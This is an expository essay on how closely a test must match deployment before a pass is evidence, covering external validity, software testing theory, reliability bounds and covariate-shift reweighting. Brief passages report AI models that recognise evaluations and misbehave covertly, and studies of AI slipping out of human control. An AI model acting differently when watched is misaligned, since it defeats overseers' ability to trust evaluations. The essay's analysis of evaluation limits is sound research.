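# How close a test must be to deployment before passing it is evidence

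## What a passed test claims about deployment

Engineers test software, machines and machine-learning models before people rely on them. A test environment is the full set of conditions under which they test a system: its inputs, its surroundings, its tools and permissions, and the way they score its results. Deployment is the system's intended use, with real users and consequences. The two always differ somewhere, if only because the test comes first. A pass therefore supports a claim about deployment only if there is a reason to expect the result to carry over. Social scientists call this the problem of external validity, and they face it when they apply a trial's result to a new town or country.

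The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that an AI model's performance on tests before release does not currently predict reliably how useful or risky it will be afterwards. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong test scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

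### The missing premise

The reasoning from a test to deployment has this form:

1. The system passed in test environment E.
2. E resembles deployment D in every respect that affects the result.
3. So the system will work in D.

The test supplies line 1. People usually leave line 2 unstated, and the test result does not support it. Suppose a delivery robot completes 3,000 test trips without a failure, 2,700 on dry streets and 300 on wet ones, and its makers plan to deploy it in a city where 40% of trips are on wet streets. The log of the test trips is excellent evidence for line 1, but it contains no information about how often it rains in the city or whether the paving there is slippery.

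(Line 1 has a smaller gap of its own. A robot that fails only rarely may get through 3,000 trips by luck, so "passed in E" is a little weaker than "works in E". More trips of the same kind narrow that gap. They do nothing for line 2.)

In *Predicting What Will Happen When We Act. What Counts for Warrant?* (2011), the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright works out what line 2 requires in social policy. She starts from the premises that a fact is evidence for a conclusion only relative to some argument, and that an argument is no stronger than its weakest premise. A randomised trial, which assigns a programme by lot, can show that the programme helped produce the outcome where the trial took place. To conclude that it will contribute somewhere else, one also needs to know that it plays a causal role there and that the supporting factors it depends on are present there for at least some people.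 The trial provides no evidence about either of these further premises.

Cartwright's *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012) describes a case where the conclusion failed. A nutrition programme in rural Tamil Nadu, India, fed children and taught mothers how to nourish them, and malnutrition fell. World Bank evaluators credited half to three quarters of the fall to that programme and others in the same areas. Bangladesh modelled a project on it. After six years, according to an assessment by Save the Children UK, malnutrition was as common inside the project areas as outside, even though carers inside them knew more about looking after children. More basic supporting factors can also be missing. Cartwright reports the worry that countries are copying a Mexican scheme, which pays mothers cash on conditions that include prenatal care, in places that have no clinics.

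The same structure holds for machine learning. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write it as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M together with assumptions A implies an inference I. They study benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Even the most modest inference, from a model's score on the test items to its expected score on new items from the same source, needs assumptions. They give three that suffice: the items were not used to build the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Even when all three hold, the inference covers only new items from that source.

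One reply is to run more tests in more varied places. Cartwright agrees that this helps. But anyone who counts past successes and projects them onto the next place is assuming that it works like the earlier ones, which is line 2 again. A trial in the place of deployment comes closer, though it still happens earlier and on a sample of people who may not represent the rest.

### Resemblance in the relevant respects

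Without line 2, only an argument from analogy remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes such an argument as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that a further similarity exists. More similarities do not necessarily make the argument stronger. Suppose the robot's makers find a test city with the same street plan, paving and crowds as the target city, but in a desert. A warehouse with a sprinkler over a few slabs of the target city's paving hardly resembles a city at all, but it is a better test of whether the wheels grip wet stone.

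Cartwright criticizes official advice to look for trials in "school settings similar to yours" because it does not state how the schools should be similar. She also criticizes a long list drawn up by researchers on a housing experiment in the United States, who would extend the results only to families who resembled the participants in their housing, surroundings and reasons for moving. She asks why the list leaves out the location of the cities. Deciding what belongs on the list requires some account of what causes the effect.

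A difference between E and D can change what the system does or the consequences of what it does. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) treats the first case formally: if a system cannot tell two inputs apart, it must respond to both in the same way. A difference that the robot's sensors do not register therefore cannot change its commands, but it can still change the outcome. If the robot does not detect a film of water, it brakes exactly as it would on dry stone, but it slides.

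Learned models make the first route hard to check, because nobody chose the features they respond to. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites a study of pneumonia detection in which models performed differently across hospitals. The study found evidence that the models could exploit hospital-specific information, even though a doctor would consider the hospital's identity irrelevant to the diagnosis. Which similarities between test and deployment matter thus depends on the system as well as the place, so two robots intended for the same city may need different tests.

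### How test and deployment can differ

Most differences that turn out to matter fall under one of these headings, and several can occur at once.

- The mix of inputs. An operational profile is the list of situations a system meets in use, with the share of use that each makes up. The robot's test had 10% wet trips and the city has 40%. Any such mismatch is a distribution shift.

- Surroundings and tools. The robot may have had a strong radio link throughout its test and lose it between tall buildings.

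- Permissions and consequences. During the test an engineer walks behind the robot with a stop button. An AI agent that edits a copy of a database in testing may have the power to delete the real one later.

- The scoring criterion. The makers count a trip as a success if the parcel arrives, while the customer also wants it dry. With AI models a program often marks the answers, and a score can move when testers replace that judge and leave the answers unchanged, as *What Lies Beyond Perception* notes.

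- The passage of time. Roadworks begin, and the robot's map goes out of date. A language model meets words and events that are newer than its test.

- Users' reactions. Once pedestrians learn that the robot always stops for them, some will step out in front of it. Cartwright describes an older version of this point from the Chicago School of economics: when a government acts on a regularity, people adjust, and the regularity may disappear.

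- The version of the system. A software update after the last test trip makes the deployed robot a slightly different robot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises readers to take a single study as informative about one specific configuration, since AI systems change quickly.

- The system's knowledge that it is in a test. Some AI models show evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognise a test as a test, whether or not they say so or act on it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reviews experiments in which covert misbehaviour rose when researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation.

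### Four claims and the closeness each one needs

What the tester wants to conclude determines how many of these differences are acceptable. *The Evaluation Differential* separates two questions that people often treat as one, namely whether the setting approximates deployment and which claims the measurements can support. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, recommend starting with the claim and then asking what evidence it needs. Most of the conclusions people want to draw from a test fall into four kinds of claim.

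The least demanding claim is that a certain failure is possible. If the robot tips over at a wet kerb on one test trip, that is enough to show that it can. For the claim to apply to deployment, the city only needs to have kerbs of that sort. The rest of the test can be artificial, as long as the artificial parts did not cause the fall.

A test can support the claim that system A is better than system B even if its conditions differ from deployment, as long as the differences don't change which system does better. This often holds for image classifiers. Freiesleben and Zezulka review work on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and find that models' scores dropped considerably on other image collections but their order stayed largely the same. They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about how models rank much better than claims about their error rates.

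But rankings can reverse when the mix of conditions changes. Suppose robot A fails on 1 dry trip in 1,000 and 1 wet trip in 100, and robot B fails on 1 trip in 400 whatever the weather. If 10% of trips are wet, A has 1.9 failures per 1,000 trips and B has 2.5. If 40% are wet, A has 4.6 and B still has 2.5. The comparison also requires that both systems face the same conditions. Lin and colleagues find that this isn't true of California's disengagement reports, in which companies recorded interventions during tests of driverless cars. Companies chose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies. The reports are useful for seeing what happened in each company's testing, but they are a poor basis for ranking the companies.

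A claim that the failure rate is about x requires an even closer match between test and deployment. The mix of situations in the test must match the operational profile, or the tester must know both mixes and correct for the difference. "Failure" must also mean the same thing in the test and in deployment. The robot's 3,000 clean trips put a ceiling on its failure rate where 10% of trips are on wet streets. The ceiling is higher for the wetter city, because only 300 of the test trips were on wet streets. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes a similar point about AI models. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from the set. The problem is worse for a general chatbot, because its makers may have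 no operational profile to match.

Passing a test cannot show that a particular failure will never occur, because even a test under exactly the conditions of deployment only samples them. In *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra calculated how long it would take to test every case for one very simple component, a computer's multiplier for 27-bit numbers. There were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications. At 2¹⁴ a second, trying each of them once would take about 30,000 years.

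Testing can show that a function has no bugs if its set of inputs is small and finite, because a tester can run them all, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. Otherwise someone has to look inside the program. Dijkstra wanted programmers to reason from a program's structure that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. This is not yet possible for general-purpose AI, and Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

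### Why a failure transfers more readily than a pass

If a robot tips over at a wet kerb in a test, it can tip over in the city if the same conditions can occur there. But the claim that the robot will not tip over covers every kerb in the city in every kind of weather, so a single relevant difference from the test can make it false. Dijkstra wrote that program testing serves "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence".

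As with robots, an event that occurs in a test for dangerous abilities in AI models is better evidence than one that does not. The labels cause some confusion because they are reversed. When testers check whether a model can break into computers, the reassuring result is that it fails. Barnett and Thiergart argue that success at a task establishes a lower bound on ability, while failure establishes no upper bound, since the testers may have prompted the model badly or supplied poor tools. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error. With different software around it, built by a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

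Some failures don't transfer to deployment because the test itself is faulty. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, although about 20% of them could plausibly carry several. A model's answer usually counts as correct if that label is among its five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a photograph of a dog sitting in a street for which the guesses "standard schnauzer", "giant schnauzer", "mailbox", "street sign" and "Irish terrier" count as an error because none matches the single label, though all are plausible.

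In other cases the test is unrealistic. A robot's fall from a kerb half a metre high is no evidence about how it would do in a city without such kerbs. If an engineer makes it fail by blinding its cameras, the failure matters only if something in the city could blind them too. When testers go looking for a failure, even a realistic one, its rate in testing doesn't show how often it would happen in use, because their search made it more common. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades the validity of studies of AI systems slipping out of human control on three criteria, one of which is whether the study's setting differs meaningfully from deployment. If a study's validity is insufficient on any of the three, the paper classes the claim as speculative, even if the study observed the bad behaviour.

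## Unit tests and failure-free runs under matching conditions

Even when the test conditions match deployment in every respect that affects the result, a pass covers only the inputs tried, and the system will receive others. Programmers deal with this either by choosing inputs that represent many others, or by drawing inputs at random and calculating how often the system could still fail.

### What one passed input shows

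A unit test runs one small piece of a program, often a single function, on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. The delivery robot's software might have a function that should accept parcels of 20 kg or less and refuse heavier ones. A programmer tries 12 kg, the function accepts the parcel, and the test passes. If the output depends only on the weight, this version of the function will accept a 12 kg parcel every time.

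The result for a 12 kg parcel doesn't by itself show what happens to a 13 kg parcel. The programmer infers that by reading the code. If the code contains a single comparison with 20, both weights follow the same path through it, so a test of one can stand in for a test of the other. Partition testing extends this idea to whole programs. Testers divide the possible inputs into classes that they expect the program to treat alike, then try one or a few inputs from each class.

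That expectation can be wrong. If the programmer typed "less than 20" instead of the specified "20 or less", the function rejects parcels of exactly 20 kg, but tests at 12 kg and 25 kg still pass.

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, give conditions under which testing a few inputs is enough to prove a program correct. The conditions apply to the criterion, which is the rule for choosing sets of test inputs. A criterion is reliable if the program either passes every set it allows or fails every one. It is valid if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one allowed set exposes it. When a criterion is both reliable and valid, passing a single allowed set proves the program correct. If the program contained an error, it would fail at least one allowed set because the criterion is valid, and would therefore fail them all because the criterion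 is reliable, including the set it passed.

The faulty parcel function shows how a criterion can lack either property. The criterion "one weight of 20 kg or less and one above" is not reliable, because the pair 12 and 25 passes while the pair 20 and 25 fails. "One weight below 20 kg and one above" is reliable, because every such pair passes, but it isn't valid, because no such pair includes 20 kg, the only weight the function gets wrong. The theorem is sound, but to use it the tester has to show that a criterion has both properties for a program whose errors nobody has found yet.

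### Classes of inputs compared with random draws

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, doubt that testers can show that a class of inputs is homogeneous, meaning that the program either succeeds on all of them or fails on all of them. Knowing that every class is homogeneous, and which ones contain failures, would amount to a proof that the program is correct or incorrect, so there would be no need to test. In one of their examples, a program classifies triangles by type. It correctly labels the equilateral triangle a tester picks, but it may still label other equilateral triangles isosceles.

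Real classes are therefore imperfect. To see how much they help, Hamlet and Taylor compared partition testing with the same number of inputs drawn at random from the whole range. If a program fails on a share p of its inputs, n random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When they varied the settings of an earlier model by Duran and Ntafos, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing at finding a failure. In one case from that earlier work, 32 random tests did as well as 25 classes with one test each.

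Making the classes more homogeneous changed little. Partition testing gained a real advantage when some classes had a much higher failure rate than the program as a whole, that is, when the testers already had a good idea where the bugs were. Hamlet and Taylor therefore recommend extra tests for routines written by the least experienced programmer or changed late in the project.

Tests of this sort are good for finding bugs, but passing them all is poor evidence of everyday reliability. Hamlet and Taylor estimate that passing 100 tests, one for each of 100 classes of input, gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about 1 time in 25. Their comparisons rest on assumptions about how failures are spread over the inputs, and they accept that experiments could prove those assumptions wrong. The figure of 1 in 25 depends much less on the assumptions, because 100 random tests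 would give roughly the same figure.

### Neighbouring inputs in a learned model

The inference from 12 kg to 13 kg was safe because the code was short enough to read. When engineers can't check the code this way, a program's success on one input is little evidence that it will handle another. A bridge that carries a 10-tonne lorry will normally carry a 5-tonne one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that engineers cannot assume this kind of continuity in programs, because they fail on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from excessive load.

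The step is even weaker for a learned model. Suppose the robot uses a neural network to find kerbs in camera images. The network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted in training, so there is no line comparing something with 20 for a programmer to read. Programmers also often check whether their unit tests have run every line of the code, but a simple network does the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every image, so the first test image runs every line and the check doesn't show how thorough the tests are.

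The classes are also a problem because the network may not group images by the tester's categories, such as "wet kerbs at dusk", but in some other way, for instance by the glare of a certain type of street lamp. Ten passed tests on wet kerbs at dusk could then all fall within one of the network's groups and leave another untested.

An alteration too slight for a person to notice can change an image classifier's answer. Such cases are exceptions, because many networks respond to most small changes in an image with small changes in output. The same can't be said of programs with many branches. But testers can't find the exceptions by reading the network, so passing a test on one image is weak evidence that the classifier will get any particular similar image right. Testers of learned models therefore rely mostly on large samples and average scores.

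### Parts that pass alone and fail together

Unit tests also leave out the connections between parts. Suppose one module of the robot's software reports speed in metres per second, and another, which calculates stopping distance, takes speeds in kilometres per hour. Each passes its own tests, because those tests use the units it was written for. When the modules are connected, a robot moving at 2 metres per second calculates its stopping distance as if it were moving at 2 kilometres per hour. If it can slow down by 1 metre per second each second, it needs 2 metres to stop but calculates that it needs only 15 centimetres.

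Two modules can each meet their own specification and still fail together because one makes a wrong assumption about the other. Only a test of both together can expose this error. Software that works in one system can also fail in another, as when software that had worked on the Ariane 4 rocket led to the loss of the first Ariane 5. A change can also pass all its unit tests and still be unfit for the larger program, which is one reason maintainers reject some AI-written patches that pass.

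Engineers calculate the reliability of a machine from that of its parts. If 20 parts each work on 99.9% of trips, fail independently, and must all work for the trip to succeed, the machine works on about 98% of trips. Littlewood and Strigini object that for software, such a model usually comes from the design itself, so it assumes that control passes between modules as the designer planned and omits some of the typical mistakes. Johnson and Butler write in *Design for Validation* that accurate reliability analysis is practical only if few components interact and their failures affect one another in simple ways. Engineers can design a system to meet these conditions, but a large program that has grown over years seldom meets them.

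### The bound from a failure-free run

Random testing of the whole system avoids both difficulties. The tester only measures how often it fails, and doesn't have to know which inputs resemble each other or how the parts interact.

Let p be the probability that the robot fails on a trip, and suppose it completes n independent trips without a failure. Each trip succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely such a run becomes. To find a ceiling for p, look for the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

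(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trips without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000 trips, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5 in 100 such test programmes would finish without a failure. At 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/3,000, or about one failure in 650 trips.

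The "95%" describes the method, not the probability that this robot is better than the ceiling, which would depend on what one believed about the robot beforehand. The ceiling is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the true failure rate may be far lower. The test cannot distinguish a robot that fails once in 10,000 trips from one that never fails. The makers can say that they have excluded a failure rate much worse than 1 in 1,000, but a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day could still average one failure a day.

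A single failure among the 3,000 trips would raise the ceiling to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 630. If the makers repaired the fault, they could not count the 2,999 successful trips as trips by the repaired robot, because it would be a different system from the one tested.

### What the calculation assumes

The derivation used four assumptions, and the makers can break any of them without seeing a failure.

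The trials must be independent. If the makers sent the robot along the same 30 routes 100 times each, and the outcome depended only on the route, they have 30 trials, not 3,000, and the ceiling on the failure rate is about 1 in 10.

They must also come from the operational profile, the mix of situations in real use. *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes how to draw up a profile and use it to guide development and testing. Musa's slides from 1999 give the example of a telephone system whose operations include answered voice calls with no pager involved (18%), unanswered calls of the same kind (17%) and fax calls (15%). A tester who follows this profile makes 18 of every 100 tests answered voice calls with no pager. Likewise, the robot's ceiling of 1 in 1,000 holds only for the mix of wet and dry trips in its test.

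Sampling by the profile gives rare situations few tests, even when failures in them would be disastrous. If the robot meets a level crossing once in 5,000 trips, 3,000 random trips will probably include none. Hamlet and Taylor, despite their doubts, regard tests aimed at particular classes as the only way to find such failures. The makers therefore need both kinds of test, and should keep the results separate because only the random trips count towards n.

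The system must stay the same during the test and afterwards. Koopman (2025), an engineer who works on the safety of driverless cars, warned in a mailing-list discussion that every software update and every change in the surroundings potentially invalidates earlier experience. Updates may come every week, and many are harmless, but the makers need a reason to believe that an update has made nothing worse before they can count earlier trips in full. Littlewood and Strigini note that the harm a bad repair can do has no upper limit.

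Finally, somebody or something must recognise failures reliably. If the makers' checks catch only half of them, a clean log means only that no failure was detected. Detected failures occur at a rate of p/2, so the ceiling for p doubles to 6/n, or 1 in 500. Software testers call whatever judges outputs right or wrong an oracle. A program that encodes and decodes messages can serve as its own oracle, because the decoded message should match the original. Hamlet and Taylor also mention a test of colour printer software in which people compared the output by eye with samples from similar printers. They write that in most cases no oracle exists, and that without an automatic one nobody can check millions of random tests.

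### The price of very low failure rates

The upper bound on the failure rate falls only as 1/n, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many failure-free trials. Claiming a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials, and claiming one below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. A computer may run 3 million trials overnight if each is a short calculation, but some industries need much more testing.

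The civil aircraft requirement that Littlewood and Strigini quote most prominently is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Even a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, according to a calculation they cite, and an aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, with hours in place of trips, demonstrating at 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

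Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. They also describe a feasible case, in which a system receives one input a month and a tester can try an input in a tenth of a second. The same demonstration then takes 16 days. But flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that rate would be no faster than real use.

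Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. That distance is 3 divided by the human death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

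The 275 million miles only set an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate the rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty of a count shrinks with its square root and (1.96/0.2)² is 96. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles are enough to set an upper limit on the injury rate.

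By 2015, Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles. Driverless taxis have since gone much further, and 275 million miles is no longer unrealistic for a large fleet. As the mileage grows, the assumptions matter more. Koopman calls the RAND calculation dated and lists changes in software and surroundings among the threats to any conclusion drawn from it. He also notes that the rate for human drivers varies with conditions, so a company can make its cars look safer by comparing their low-risk miles with a human average that includes high-risk ones.

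One way software engineers have tried to reduce testing is to track a program's reliability as they remove bugs and extrapolate the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini show why the improvement slows down. In their data from a command and control system, reaching an average time between failures of 289 units took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching 1,054 units took 70 times that longer interval. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining bugs are harder to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the record of a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. They estimated that reaching their target would require removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

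Another method is to have three teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more fail together about 3 times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours. Testers only need to measure the failure rate of each version, which is quick. But the result depends on independence. Without it, Butler and Finelli calculate that the failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 100 per hour.

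Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too. For very reliable systems, nobody can check by testing whether versions fail independently. If joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for a century and would most likely see none.

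### Combining the test with what engineers know about the design

One reply is that engineers already know something about a system before they test it, including how they built it, what they proved about it and how similar systems have fared. They can use Bayesian inference to combine this knowledge with test results. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it as evidence comes in.

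Littlewood and Strigini show that the conclusion drawn from a failure-free run depends heavily on the prior. With a prior that represents almost complete ignorance, the chance that a system survives a further time t after running for a time t₀ without failure is t₀/(t + t₀). So after 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and it would need a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of surviving another billion. A stronger prior can justify more confidence, but most of that confidence then comes from the prior rather than the test. In their example, assessors who want a median time to failure of a million hours, and test for only 1,000, must essentially believe the million-hour figure before they start.

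An assessor may also be unable to justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have applied to driverless cars and other systems, needs only a partial one. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

Suppose the robot's assessors are 90% sure, before the first trip, that it fails at most once in 10,000 trips. They want to claim that it fails at most once in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the good rate at which a clean run is least likely, and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, the bad rate at which a clean run is most likely. After n clean trips, the probability that the claim is true is then at least

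0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

After 3,000 trips this is 99.3%. Reaching 95% takes about 830 trips instead of 3,000, and the 95% is now a probability that the claim is true. If the assessors had been only 50% sure at the start, 3,000 trips would bring them to 94%. For the stricter claim of 1 in 10,000, their confidence stays at 90% however many clean trips they add, because the least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% at a rate barely above the limit, where the robot would pass almost as often as if it met the claim. To raise their confidence, they would have to defend a further claim about the design.

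Sometimes the assessors can argue that a program contains no relevant fault. In a 2011 article that looks back on their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini hold that careful development and proof are evidence for a "probability of perfection", the probability that the program has no such fault, and not for any particular failure rate. If the assessors are 90% sure that there is no fault, and assume nothing else, then after a failure-free run the chance of another of the same length is at least 97%, compared with 50% for the ignorant assessor.

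The prior has to rest on something other than the test, or the assessors count the test results twice. Proofs are one source, but they apply to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Simple designs and small changes to trusted ones are also grounds for confidence. A learned model usually has neither a proof nor a simple design, so assessors are left with the record of earlier models from the same process.

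Such a record supports only a moderate prior. If a method has succeeded in all of n projects and nothing else was known about it beforehand, the expected chance that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, close to what the robot's assessors assumed. But this holds only if the new robot is similar to its predecessors, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of similarity between programs. "Success" must also mean that each earlier robot failed at most once in 10,000 trips, and showing this for just one robot at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 trips without a failure.

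## The theory of carrying results to different conditions

A test run with no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If developers know how the mix of situations in deployment differs from the mix in the test, they can often correct this bound for deployment, but the correction depends on further assumptions about deployment conditions.

### Reweighting the robot's trips

The robot's ceiling of 1 in 1,000 came from a test in which 90% of trips were dry and 10% were wet. In the target city, 60% are dry and 40% are wet. The density ratio of a situation is its share of deployment divided by its share of the test. For dry trips it is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and for wet trips it is 0.4/0.1, or 4.

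Let d be the failure rate on dry trips and w the failure rate on wet ones. At 95% confidence, the clean run shows that

0.9d + 0.1w ≤ 0.001.

The failure rate in the city is 0.6d + 0.4w, where d and w are the failure rates on dry and wet trips. It is highest if the robot never fails on dry trips and fails on 1 wet trip in 100, the highest wet failure rate the test could have missed. The city's rate is then 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.004. The ceiling has been multiplied by the largest density ratio, which is 4, and has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250.

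The makers would have reached the same ceiling with 750 clean trips in the city's own mix, since 3/750 is also 0.004. To get back to 1 in 1,000, they need 1,200 clean wet trips, 900 more than they have, and extra dry trips would not help. If they had known the city's weather before they started, 3,000 trips would have been enough, 1,800 dry and 1,200 wet.

The density ratios can also correct an estimate when the test did produce failures. Suppose the robot had failed on 3 dry trips and 3 wet ones, or 0.2% of the total. To estimate the rate in the city, the makers count each dry failure as 0.67 of a failure and each wet one as 4. That makes 14 failures in 3,000 trips, or 0.47%. In general,

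deployment failure rate = average over test trips of (density ratio × outcome),

where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

The corrected estimate is less precise, because it depends heavily on the 300 wet trips. To see how much less, suppose for simplicity that every trip's outcome has the same variance. The weighted average is then as precise as a plain average over

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

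trips. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size. The robot's weights add up to 3,000 and their squares to 6,000, so the effective sample size is 1,500, half the trips the makers drove. They should not put 1,500 into the 3/n formula, though. That would give a ceiling of 1 in 500, which is too low, because the formula for effective sample size assumes that failures are about as common on dry streets as on wet ones. The ceiling has to allow for the possibility that they all happen on wet ones.

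*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes such weights as unbiased but numerically unstable when developers use them to train models. It also describes the compromise of raising each density ratio to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the robot's weights become 0.82 and 2, and the effective sample size rises to about 2,600. The estimate becomes more precise, but it falls to 0.30%, which would be right for a city where 21% of trips are wet, not for the makers' target city.

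### Overlap and covariate shift

Reweighting works only under two conditions. One is overlap, meaning that every situation in deployment also had a chance of appearing in the test. Suppose 1% of trips in the city meet snow and no test trip did. The density ratio for snow is then 0.01 divided by zero. The robot might fail on every snowy trip or on none, so the ceiling rises from 0.4% to about 1.4%. Another 100,000 trips on dry and wet streets would not reduce the uncertainty about snow. Thirty clean trips in snow would put the ceiling on the failure rate there at 3/30, or 10%. Since only 1% of trips are snowy, snow would then add at most a tenth of a percentage point to the overall ceiling.

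The other condition is covariate shift, an assumption researchers trace to Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Inputs may become more or less common, but the right answer for each input must stay the same. For the robot, whose makers only sort trips into dry and wet, this means the failure rate on wet trips must be the same in the city as in the test.

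The failure rate on wet trips may not carry over if the city's rain is heavier. The makers could split "wet" into drizzle, steady rain and flooding, and assume only that the failure rate within each of these carries over. This is easier to believe, but the 300 wet trips now have to cover all three conditions, and perhaps none of them included flooding. Describing the situations more finely makes covariate shift more plausible but overlap less plausible.

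Almost every camera image is unique. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that when the set of possible inputs is much larger than either sample, the same input is unlikely to appear in both. When no input appears in both, the labels cannot contradict the assumption of covariate shift.

A formula for the failure rate can sometimes replace weights. Shimodaira studied how to fit a statistical model to one mix of inputs for use on another. With large samples, weighting by the density ratio is best if the form of the model is wrong, but equal weights are best if it is right. So if the makers knew the correct form of the relation between water depth and failure, they could fit it to all 3,000 trips with equal weights and apply it to the city. They could also calculate a failure rate for water deeper than any in the test, though they would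 have no test trips to check the formula at that depth.

### Estimating the ratio from unlabelled inputs

The robot's makers can get the share of wet trips from weather records. Images usually have no such record, so developers often train a classifier to tell test inputs from deployment inputs and use its probabilities to estimate the density ratio. Suppose they mix 3,000 images from the test with 3,000 from the city, one per trip. The mix has 300 wet images from the test and 1,200 from the city, so a good classifier gives a wet image an 80% chance of coming from the city. That is odds of 4 to 1, so the density ratio is 4. For a dry image the chance is 40%, or odds of 0.67 to 1, so the ratio is 0.67.

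This requires images from the city but no labels, so the makers could collect them with a camera on a bicycle before any robot drives there. The weak point is the classifier used to estimate the ratios. *JAWS* (2022), a paper on measuring the uncertainty of predictions under covariate shift, notes that the true ratios are often unavailable and that results then depend on how good the estimates are. Errors matter most for the inputs with the largest weights. If the classifier gives an image a 98% chance of coming from the city when the true chance is 99%, the odds are 49 instead of 99, and the image gets about half the weight it should.

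*Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) uses the same technique in a harder case, where the relation between inputs and right answers may also change. It estimates a separate ratio for each class of answer, so developers need inputs labelled by class from both the old setting and the new one.

### A bound that needs no density ratios

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, take a different approach. They replace the separate ratios with one overall distance between the two sets of inputs, and they don't assume that the right answers stay the same. Their result applies to models that sort inputs into two classes, such as safe and slippery stone. Leaving aside an allowance for sampling error,

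deployment error ≤ test error + D + λ.

The bound holds for every model in some chosen class, for example all linear classifiers that use the same features. D measures how much the test and deployment inputs differ for models in that class. For each pair of models in the class, the share of inputs on which their outputs differ may change between the test and deployment. D is the size of the largest such change.

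λ measures whether a single model could do well in both places. For each model in the class, add its test error to its deployment error. λ is the smallest total.

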